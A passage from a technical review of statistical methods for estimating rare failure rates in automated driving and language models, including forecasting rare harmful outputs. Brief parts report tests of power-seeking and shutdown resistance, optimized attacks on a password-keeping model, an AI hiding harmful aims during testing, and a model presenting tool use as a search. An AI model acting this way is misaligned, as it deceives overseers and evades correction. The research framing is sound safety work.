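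Several groups have since extended the approach. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars and chose the threshold using several criteria together. Åsljung's 2022 thesis uses extrapolation to monitor a fleet after release. In simulation, the monitor stopped unsafe software much sooner than waiting for collisions would have. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), other researchers have used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Researchers still use time to collision despite the Chalmers result. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning* (2026) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to it to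 predict crashes at intersections.

### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

A language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation as a severity measure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behavior. One way to measure it is to sample many responses and count. A much cheaper way is to calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful response, although this misses other wordings. Their forecast works as follows:

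1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m evaluation queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each estimate S, the share of queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = a × ψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n future queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

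This is the Gumbel-tail method, named after one of the standard extreme value distributions. A straight line here is equivalent to a generalized Pareto tail with a shape of zero, so the method assumes the shape rather than estimating it.

Suppose that among 1,000 evaluation queries, one in 100 scores above −2.0 (an elicitation probability of 0.06%) and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5 (1.1%). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the highest score, so extending the line gives −1.0 (6.6%) for the worst of 10,000 queries and −0.5 (19%) for the worst of 100,000. A developer who saw no query succeed more than about 1% of the time would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 users' queries to succeed about one time in five.

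Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries, and compared the forecasts with results for much larger sets. They did this for several Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The alternative method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

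| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, with one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal model did worst on the share of risky queries, with an average error of several thousandfold. The Gumbel-tail model's errors were smaller, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. About a third of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

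The method was more accurate when elicitation probabilities were higher. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, and the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would produce the keyword in more than half of its responses. Errors were also small in multiple-choice tests of whether system prompts led a model to seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended use.

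### Future queries that differ from past ones

In these experiments, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same generator, so they were similar by design. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would require six.

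Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, the public collection of chats. They forecast the highest probability, over a set of prompts, that a model would start its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

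They trace the errors to three causes:

- Chance variation in the few highest scores. With ten scores and the usual way of estimating S, this tends to make forecasts slightly too high.
- A curved tail. If high scores are more common than a straight line implies, the forecast is too low, and if they are less common, it is too high.
- A rare kind of query that is missing from the evaluation set. This makes forecasts too low, possibly by a great deal.

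The third cause matters most for hazards. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized by computer. A set of 891 deployment prompts usually contained at least one such attack, but a set of 44 evaluation prompts usually contained none, so the line usually described only the ordinary prompts. When they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount in their extremes, given enough queries.

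Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest scores do follow the line, which reduced the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. Only developers who can retrain the model and already have many examples of the attacks they expect can do this.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports the more favorable result that harm estimates from 30% of its 7,725 queries reliably predicted the risk from the other 70%. But the queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. If paraphrases of the same original appeared on both sides of the split, the test provides little evidence that such estimates would predict the risk from new kinds of query.

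### How many samples direct counting needs

Ahn, Juneja and colleagues questioned whether extreme value methods are worth using for moderately rare events. Their paper, *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (2025), starts from direct counting. Estimating a probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 480/p independent samples, or enough to observe about 480 events. (The textbook normal approximation gives 384 events, and the more cautious formula they prove gives about 1,100.) For a probability of one in a million, that is 480 million samples. The shuttle's wheelchair crossings, which occur at a rate of 0.0082 an hour, would require about 58,500 hours of driving.

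An analyst needs far fewer samples if they know which family of distributions the data follow. With an exponential distribution, P(X > x) = e^(−λx), so even ordinary values help to estimate λ, and λ determines the whole tail. To estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10%, the analyst must estimate λ to within about 0.7%. By the formulas in Ahn and colleagues, this takes about 150,000 samples, compared with about 18,000 for a normal distribution with known variance.

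Choosing the wrong family of distributions can make the estimate badly wrong. For example, for a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a normal distribution gives a chance of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3, while a generalized Pareto distribution gives a chance about 1,000 times higher.

Extreme value theory is meant to avoid the need to choose a family of distributions, since its formula holds approximately for many of them. But Ahn and colleagues found that, for probabilities of about one in a million or higher, their extreme value estimator needed more samples than counting did, even when the data followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly. When the data followed it only approximately, more than a billion samples didn't bring the estimate of a one-in-a-million probability within 10% of the truth at any threshold they tried. They conclude that counting may be the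 most reliable option for probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100, where researchers often use extreme value methods.

The first of these findings depends on how Ahn and colleagues fitted the distribution. They estimated its shape with the Hill estimator, which is designed for heavy tails, while the Chalmers researchers used maximum likelihood. In the exact case, with a shape of 0.5 as in Ahn and colleagues' work, the standard large-sample formula implies that maximum likelihood would need only about half a million samples, a thousandth of the number needed for counting. The finding for approximate data is more worrying, because a better fitting method can't correct for a tail that doesn't have the assumed form.

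### When the error probability dominates

Ahn and colleagues also point out a problem with the usual 95% confidence. Suppose an estimate is within a relative error δ of the truth except with probability δ₀. A very cautious analyst might assume that the event is certain whenever the estimate fails. The cautious probability is then

δ₀ + (1 − δ₀) × (1 + δ) × p

When p is one in a million and δ₀ is 0.05, this is slightly more than 5%, and p hardly affects it. They recommend making δ₀ about as small as p. For direct counting, this requires fewer extra samples than it might seem, because the number needed grows only with log(2/δ₀). Lowering δ₀ from 0.05 to one in a million requires about four times as many samples.

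A milder version of the argument applies to any extrapolation, even when the analyst doesn't assume certainty. The shuttle's middle estimate was one unavoidable collision course in 90,000 hours. With no such event in 10,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 3,300 hours. If the analyst puts a 5% probability on the extrapolation being wrong and the true rate being that high, the average rate becomes one in about 39,000 hours. More than half of that average comes from the 5% chance that the extrapolation is wrong. Collecting more near misses wouldn't reduce this contribution much unless they also made the analyst more confident in the model.

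### Choosing between counting and extrapolation

Few hazard analyses need 10% accuracy. Ten independent events fix the rate to within a factor of about two, which is usually enough to rank hazards. An analyst who has that many events should count them, because counting requires no assumption about the tail. The same applies if more samples are easy to collect, as they often are in simulation or when a developer can run a million more queries. Deliberately oversampling failures and then reweighting them can further reduce the number of samples needed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods for language models, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using one of them to get more precise elicitation probabilities for forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

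Extrapolation is useful when the data contain no events and more data cannot be obtained. Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* presents the method as a way to predict collision frequencies from data without collisions. Counting zero collisions in 250,000 km shows only that collisions are probably at least 83,000 km apart on average, far short of the benchmark of 3.85 million km. The near misses gave a much more informative estimate, and the extrapolation went only about 15 times beyond the distance driven.

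For the shuttle, the analyst should report the extrapolated range, from one event in 21,000 hours to one in 4.7 million, along with the counting limit of one in 3,300 hours. If the hazard is acceptable even at the counting limit, the analyst doesn't need to extrapolate. If it is acceptable only at the optimistic end of the range, the near misses don't establish that the hazard is acceptable, and the developers need more driving data or a shuttle that leaves more room to brake.

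## From the frequency of a situation to the frequency of failures in it

The weighted estimate is that the shuttle meets a wheelchair user crossing at night in rain 0.0082 times an hour. The analyst multiplies this exposure by the failure rate, here the probability that the detector misses the person, to estimate how often such a meeting becomes dangerous. The development data help estimate both numbers, but a clip that is good evidence for one may be useless for the other.

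### Why the failure rate needs held-out clips

A training clip of a person crossing the road is sound evidence of exposure, because the person crossed whatever the developers later did with the recording. The detector's error rate on such clips is a poor guide to its failure rate, though, because the developers adjusted the detector until it found the people in them. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports training and test errors for five classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, the classifier misclassified 2.0% of the training images and 8.5% of the test images. On one artificial dataset the figures were 0.37% and 8.0%, so the training error was too low by a factor of more than 20.

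The developers kept the version of the detector that did best on the validation clips, so its score on them probably overstates its performance somewhat. The test clips give a fair measurement as long as nobody uses them to make choices about the detector.

The test clips also have to be independent of the training clips. The shuttle's developers divided their clips at random, and a ten-second crossing usually spans two clips, so half of a crossing can end up in the training data and half in the test data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 lists nearly identical frames on both sides of the split as a lack of independence. Dividing the data by drive, or by week if the same people cross outside the same clinic every evening, avoids most of this overlap.

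### What twelve crossings can show

Suppose that 12 of the shuttle's 24 crossings are in properly separated test data and that the detector finds all 12 people. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate q solves

(1 − q)¹² = 0.05

which gives q = 22%. Multiplying this by the upper limit for exposure, 0.035 per hour, gives about 0.008 hazardous failures an hour, or one in 130 hours. (Either limit may be wrong, so the confidence in the product is about 92.5%, not 95%.) A perfect score on every available test case therefore leaves open a failure rate that no operator would accept.

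Even this bound assumes that the 12 crossings are typical, but 23 of the 24 came from flagged clips. Crossings in flagged clips may be harder than average, because the trigger fires when the system has trouble, or easier, because it may not fire when the detector misses a person completely.

The inclusion weights correct for this in the same way as they do for exposure:

failure rate = total weight of missed crossings / total weight of all crossings

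If the detector had found the person in all 23 flagged crossings and missed the one in the unflagged clip, the raw failure rate would be 1 in 24, or 4%, while the weighted rate would be 59/82, or 72%. If the unflagged crossing isn't among the 12 test cases, the bound of 22% applies only to flagged crossings, which are 28% of the total by the weighted estimate, and the analyst has no held-out evidence about the rest.

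Developers who build a test set to find faults deliberately distort the failure rate. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) recommends building test sets this way. In its process, new test data are effective if adding them lowers the measured performance, and engineers can set a minimum threshold to filter out data that expose too little. Measured performance fell in both of the paper's trials, one on a stop-sign recognizer and the other on a system that finds railway tracks in images. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate depends on how well the engineers searched.

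### Why splitting the product doesn't shorten the drive

Suppose, for illustration, that the shuttle may miss a wheelchair user at night in rain at most once in 10 million hours. The evidence required follows in three steps:

1. At 0.0082 crossings an hour, the detector may miss at most one person in 82,000.
2. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 246,000 crossings without a miss.
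3. At 0.0082 crossings an hour, the shuttle needs 30 million hours to meet that many.

An analyst who ignored exposure and counted failures per hour would also need 30 million hours, since 3 divided by one in 10 million is 30 million. Exposure cancels out because a rarer situation needs fewer crossings, but the shuttle takes proportionally longer to meet each one. A fleet of 100 shuttles running 5,000 hours a year each would take 60 years to accumulate those hours.

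*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this point about whole vehicles. Demonstrating their reliability on injuries and deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Even under aggressive testing assumptions, the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety on these measures.

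A contributor to a system-safety mailing list objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Developers take many precautions before a vehicle goes on the road, so the realistic question is how much failure-free driving adds to their existing confidence. The contributor conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

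Suppose engineers are 90% sure that failures are negligibly rare, and otherwise expect an average of one every 100,000 hours. After 300,000 hours of driving without a failure, they can be 99.4% sure that failures are negligibly rare. But if the alternative is one failure every million hours, the same driving raises their confidence only to 92%, because a system with that failure rate would probably also have had no failures in that time.

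Splitting the product is useful when engineers can produce the crossings themselves. Running 246,000 crossings would take 12,300 hours on a test track with one crossing every three minutes, but only 41 hours in simulation with 100 machines that each take a minute per crossing. An analyst who allows for the upper limit of exposure needs about 1.05 million crossings, which is still feasible in simulation.

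However, staged crossings give the right failure rate only if their mix of speeds, distances, clothing and rain matches that of real crossings. Engineers also have to stage or simulate each situation separately, whereas driving tests every hazard at once, including hazards nobody has listed.

### Importance sampling in simulation

Most simulated crossings are easy, so a simulator that draws them in their natural proportions spends nearly all its time on cases the shuttle handles. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often and then reduces their weight. If x stands for the parameters of a crossing, such as speed and distance, f(x) is their density in real traffic and g(x) is the density the engineers choose to sample from, then

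failure rate ≈ (1/N) × sum over N runs of R(xₖ) × f(xₖ) / g(xₖ)

R is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio f/g serves the same purpose as the inclusion weights for clips.

Suppose that in 1% of crossings the person enters the road close to the shuttle, that it fails in 10% of these, and that it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. The engineers simulate 1,000 crossings, half of them close:

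| | Share of real crossings | Share of simulated crossings | Weight | Runs | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 50 |
| Not close | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.001, with a standard error of about 14% of its value. With 1,000 crossings in natural proportions, the engineers would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none. They would need about 53,000 such crossings to match that standard error.

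An error in f carries over to the result. If 3% of real crossings are close, the true failure rate is 0.003, but the calculation will still give 0.001, and a million more runs will only make the wrong answer look more precise. When kernels and flows gave collision probabilities for motorway cut-ins that differed fortyfold, simulation couldn't show which was right, because the difference came from their estimates of f.

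A bad choice of g is less serious but can still distort the estimate. One unexpected failure among the crossings that are not close would have a weight of 1.98 and triple the estimate. If the engineers hadn't simulated any of those crossings, they couldn't have found the failure.

In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, therefore recommends drawing part of the sample from the ordinary operating distribution, f. If a tenth of the runs come from f, then g is never less than a tenth of f, and no weight can exceed 10. DNV used a statistical model to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and concentrated the other runs there. In tests on a cruise control and a small drone, this gave less variable estimates and tighter upper bounds than plain sampling. DNV says the bounds hold only if the simulator is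 realistic and the operating distribution is appropriate.

### Limited data against limited simulation

In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) measured how much of the uncertainty for a simple adaptive cruise control comes from f and how much comes from running too few simulations. They used 63 hours of recordings from 20 drivers on a 50 km route to estimate a kernel density for each of three kinds of scenario. They simulated 10,000 cases drawn from each density, used the 200 most critical to build g, and drew 10,000 more from g.

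To measure the effect of limited data, the researchers resampled the recorded scenarios with replacement, refitted the density and recalculated the weights, repeating these steps 1,000 times. Each repetition reused the same simulation results, so it needed very little extra computation. The spread of the 1,000 estimates shows how much the estimated crash probability depends on which scenarios the drivers happened to meet.

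| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Cut-in | Approaching a slower vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios recorded | 1,300 | 297 | 291 |
| Exposure per hour | 20.6 | 4.71 | 4.62 |
| Crash probability | 0.0073 | 0.0019 | 0.0092 |
| Standard error from limited data | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.0051 |
| Standard error from limited simulation | 0.00013 | 0.00009 | 0.00013 |
| Crashes per hour | 0.151 | 0.0089 | 0.043 |

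Limited data contributed 11 to 38 times as much error as limited simulation. (The crash rates are very high because the cruise control was a simplified one and no driver intervened.)

For independent estimates of exposure E and crash probability C, with standard errors s_E and s_C, the variance of the product is

E² × s_C² + C² × s_E² + s_E² × s_C²

The first term, the uncertainty in the crash probability, accounted for 93% to 98% of the total uncertainty, so counting scenarios more accurately would have helped very little. The recordings contained too few unusual examples of each kind of scenario. About 37 hours into the data, a single case of a car at 27.9 m/s approaching another at 11.5 m/s caused a visible jump in the estimated risk.

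The resampling probably understates the error. The estimated crash probabilities tended to fall as data accumulated, as they did in the comparison of kernels and flows. This is a bias, whereas resampling the same small dataset mostly shows random variation. The calculation also does not cover flaws in the simulator or kinds of scenario that nobody defined.

Exposure is a larger problem for the shuttle than it was for the cruise control, because one unflagged clip accounts for most of the estimate. The same method would still work, and it shows whether to spend money on recordings, if the first standard error dominates, or on computing, if the second does.

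### Adding up failure rates cell by cell

Zhao and colleagues applied the product of exposure and failure rate to a classifier's entire range of inputs. They divide the inputs into m small cells and calculate

probability of misclassification per input = sum over all cells of Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure rate there. The distribution of inputs in use is called the operational profile. The method has four steps:

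1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each should have one correct label.
2. Fit a kernel density to the data to estimate Opᵢ.
3. Take each cell's label from the data points in it. If it has none, use the label that the classifier itself gives most often to random inputs from the cell.
4. Feed random inputs from each cell to the classifier and count how many it gets wrong.

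A cell that contains points with different labels gets a failure rate of 1, as a precaution.

| Dataset | Test error | Average failure rate of cells | Weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, from a Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
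| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the Siemens data, the weighted figure is higher than the plain average because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. For MNIST, the weighted figure is much lower than the plain average.

The estimates for the artificial data look too low, though. If the test data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes its dataset does, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, yet for the sparse data it is almost ten times the method's estimate. The likely cause is step 3. In an empty cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong, the majority vote treats the wrong answer as correct, so the method records no failures. Zhao and colleagues admit that the vote is a strong assumption where a classifier has regions of very bad performance, which are the regions a hazard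 analysis is meant to find. Labels from training points add to the problem, because the classifier has already fitted those points.

The published upper bound for the Siemens data needs checking too. The stated formula and variance (0.000004) give a 97.5% bound of about 0.0088, but the table has 0.0049, which follows only if 0.000004 is the standard error.

Images have far too many possible cells to test them all. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) compress each image to a few numbers, fit the density to those numbers, and test the classifier on slightly altered versions of randomly chosen images. They then average the failure rates, weighting each by its density. They apply this method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a wheeled robot that recognizes five traffic signs.

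This seems to count frequency twice. If the images follow the operational profile, common kinds of image already appear more often in the random sample, so a plain average would be right. With the extra weights, a condition nine times as dense as another counts 81 times as much. For the shuttle, dry daytime driving would far outweigh all other conditions.

Both versions also assume that the data represent actual use. Zhao and colleagues note that this assumption often fails for balanced training data. Because estimating the operational profile needs no labels, they propose using raw recordings for the profile and keeping the expensive labeled data for the failure rates.

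### A separate failure rate for each situation

Cells in a space of pixels mean little to a safety engineer. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, instead divide the operational design domain into situations that people can name, such as rain at night, and keep a running estimate for each. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the expected success rate and the remaining uncertainty are

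success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The first formula is the posterior mean under a uniform prior. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If there is an 80% probability that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

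They tested this on a current object detector with the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

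The detector does badly in fog, which the overall figure doesn't show. The sample of 22 people in fog is small but enough to show a real difference, since the exact 95% interval for the success rate in fog runs from 8% to 45%. The interval would be wider if the 22 people appeared in only a few images.

These figures are posterior means, which are central estimates, although Herd and colleagues call them guarantees. A safety argument should use a lower limit, which for the foggy images is about 12% at 95% confidence.

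Weighting each situation by its frequency gives an overall success rate:

overall rate = sum over situations of P(situation) × success rate in it

For people, the formula again gave 65.3%, with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. The two figures had to agree because the frequencies and success rates came from the same images. The formula becomes useful when the frequencies come from another source. For example, if half the people a vehicle meets appear on clear days and half on rainy nights, the expected rate is about 62%.

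None of these rates is a failure rate per crossing. The detector missed 42% of the people in rainy night images, but each trial was one person in one image, and missing a distant, half-hidden person counted as much as missing someone directly ahead. A shuttle's camera takes many images during a crossing. If misses were independent from image to image, ten in a row would happen about once in 6,000 crossings. If the cause is dark clothing, which doesn't change during the crossing, the chance of ten misses in a row could be close to 42%. An analyst who has exposure per crossing should therefore measure failures per crossing too, and define how late a detection has to be to count as a miss.

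### When a performance target applies in another condition

With so few crossings at night in rain, a developer could measure the failure rate in easier conditions, but would have to assume that it also holds at night in rain. Patel and Jung tested a similar assumption in October 2026 for detectors that find cars with lidar, a laser scanner. Each detector combined four networks and discarded uncertain detections. One uncertainty score measured how much the networks disagreed on a car's position and size, and the other rose as their average confidence fell. The target limited the share of false detections among those the detector kept, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung chose the uncertainty cutoff in one condition, such as clear weather, so that the target held with 95% confidence, then applied the same cutoff in another, such as rain.

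They called the target applicable in the new condition if the whole 95% interval for the false share was within the limit, and not applicable if the whole interval was above it. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive.

With a cutoff on the confidence-based score chosen for a limit of 10%, the false share in one example rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well that score separates true from false detections gave no warning, since it went from 0.844 to 0.856. False detections had become more common and were spread differently over the frames. (The rainy recordings also came from different places, so rain may not be the only cause.)

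The transferred cutoffs that did meet a limit of 1% each discarded at least 71% of the correct detections to do so. For the shuttle, that would mean discarding correct detections of people. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

These results treat every frame as independent, but frames from the same recording are not. With frames as the unit, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer, but only five did with whole recordings as the unit. By the exact form of the rule of three, a limit of 1% requires at least 299 independent units without an error to choose a cutoff and another 368 to test it, because the test allows only half the error probability. The validation part of nuScenes, one of the two public datasets used, has 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain.

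The same calculation applies to the shuttle. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users at night in rain, its developers need at least 299 independent crossings without a miss. At 0.0082 such crossings an hour, that would take about 36,500 hours of driving. Deliberately recording on rainy nights near clinics would be much faster. The developers could still estimate exposure from the original recordings, since the new ones would overrepresent these crossings.

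### Estimating failures that nobody has found

All these methods need either observed failures or a large number of trials without one. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a way to avoid this requirement for neural networks. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything catastrophic, such as a doomsday device. The aim is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output over a given distribution of inputs, even if nobody can find an input that causes one.

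This approach estimates the probability of a failure from the network's internal structure instead of by sampling its behavior. Suppose a second network, the catastrophe detector, raises an alarm only when an output is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If researchers can find the internal feature behind each of the 20, and the features are independent and each active for one input in 100, they can estimate the probability of an alarm as (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without ever observing one.

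A more general version works through the network layer by layer:

1. Join the assistant and the catastrophe detector into one large network whose final output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.
2. Describe the inputs by a Gaussian distribution with a given mean and covariance.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance of the first layer's outputs, and treat those outputs as Gaussian too.
4. Repeat this for every layer, and take the probability that the last distribution gives to a catastrophe.

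The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ depends on the 20 features being independent, and they may not be, just like darkness and rain in the shuttle example. If one unusual kind of request activates all of them together once in a million inputs, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶. The Gaussian version allows for correlations, but a distribution with the right mean and covariance can still be badly wrong in its tail. The proposal acknowledges a related problem, which is that methods that learn features by fitting typical behavior gain little from learning a feature for lethality, since it hardly ever matters in ordinary use.

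The Alignment Research Center argues that rough estimates could still be valuable. An AI system that hides harmful aims during testing would probably slip up occasionally, perhaps too rarely for testers to notice. But it would still be far more likely to cause a catastrophe than a harmless system, which would almost never produce a complex catastrophic plan by accident. An estimate that is wrong by several orders of magnitude could therefore still be used to distinguish the two systems.

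These methods are still being researched. In the center's experiments, they did not outperform importance sampling, and nobody yet knows how to build a reliable catastrophe detector. The estimated probability also depends on the distribution of inputs the researchers start from, so an estimate for requests that testers write may not hold for those that users send.

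## Testing the estimate and finding what the data cannot show

The interval around the shuttle's estimate of 0.0082 crossings an hour accounts only for random variation, and it is correct only if the weights, the matching rule and the model are correct. An analyst can look for mistakes in these with three checks, in this order: forecasting new recordings, removing known situations from the data, and repeating the calculation with different choices.

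### Forecasting new recordings

In 300 hours the shuttle should meet only two or three wheelchair users crossing at night in rain, which is too few to test the estimate directly. The analyst can instead test the method on more common situations. Suppose the developers record 300 new hours the following spring. Before anyone opens the recordings, the analyst writes down forecasts based on the old data. The annotators then watch all the new recordings, which takes just under a month.

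| Situation | Forecast | 95% range | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing at night in rain | 123 | 88 to 158 | 239 |
| Person walking in the road in daytime rain | 60 | 36 to 84 | 118 |
| Wheelchair user crossing at night | 74 | 47 to 100 | 69 |
| Cyclist without lights at night | 45 | 25 to 65 | 48 |

The ranges allow for chance in both sets of recordings. For the top row, suppose the old data held 560 flagged matches and 60 unflagged ones, with each unflagged match weighted 59. The weighted total of 4,100 has a standard error of √(560 + 59² × 60), or 458, which is about 14 when scaled to 300 hours. Adding the square of that scaled error to the new count's variance of 123 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 18.

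Both failed forecasts involve rain. It rained in 9.8% of the new clips and 5% of the old ones, but the old and new rates per hour of rain agree. The matching and the weights are therefore probably sound, and the old recordings were probably unusually dry, the new ones unusually wet, or both. If a weather archive shows that it rains 7% of the time in a typical year, the wheelchair estimate rises from 0.0082 to about 0.0115 an hour, assuming the same proportion of rain falls at night. The new recordings prompted this correction, so the analyst needs other recordings to test it.

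Other patterns of error suggest other causes:

| Which forecasts fail | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All of them, by about the same factor | Wrong inclusion weights, duplicated clips or a mistake in the recorded hours |
| Those for situations that software matched | The matcher's error rates have changed |
| Those for combinations, but not for single conditions | A wrong model of how the conditions depend on one another |
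| Those for another city, but not for the old routes | The estimate doesn't carry over to new places |
| Many, in both directions | Events cluster, so the ranges are too narrow |

OpenAI has run this kind of check on its forecasts of model misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, its researchers finalized forecasts for 20 categories before they looked at the rates after release, though they had changed the forecasting method after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

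*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares its method with a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay as it was under the previous model. The simpler forecast did about as well. Simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, and the planned statistical test found no advantage on average (p = 0.66). Its advantage was in the categories whose rates changed most. The shuttle's analyst should also include a simple baseline, such as last year's count on the same routes.

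The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference came from the replay. Replay differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shuttle's analyst can run a similar check by applying the matcher and the weights to recordings that annotators have already watched in full.

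Forecasting is harder when the log being predicted differs more from the starting data. When OpenAI based its forecasts on 100,000 older public chats instead of recent conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Accurate forecasts of moderately rare situations are only indirect evidence that forecasts of very rare ones are accurate. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For the shuttle, good forecasts would support the weights and the matching rule, but they wouldn't justify extrapolating to collisions.

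### Removing known situations

The next check tests the estimates of what the data left out. Suppose 30 of the shuttle's 10,000 sampled encounters involve horse riders, and the analyst deletes them. Painsky's upper bound for any single unseen kind of encounter is then about 0.1%, which doesn't cover the riders' 0.3%. It would have covered any kind with nine or fewer encounters. Deleting the riders raises the true missing mass to about 1.5%, but the Good–Turing estimate stays at 1.2% because the number of kinds seen once doesn't change.

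Both formulas could still be correct, because they deal with kinds that are missing by chance. Chance would almost never remove a kind that makes up 0.3% of encounters from a sample of 10,000, but a route that avoids the riding school could. The check therefore shows the analyst how large a systematic omission the bound would miss.

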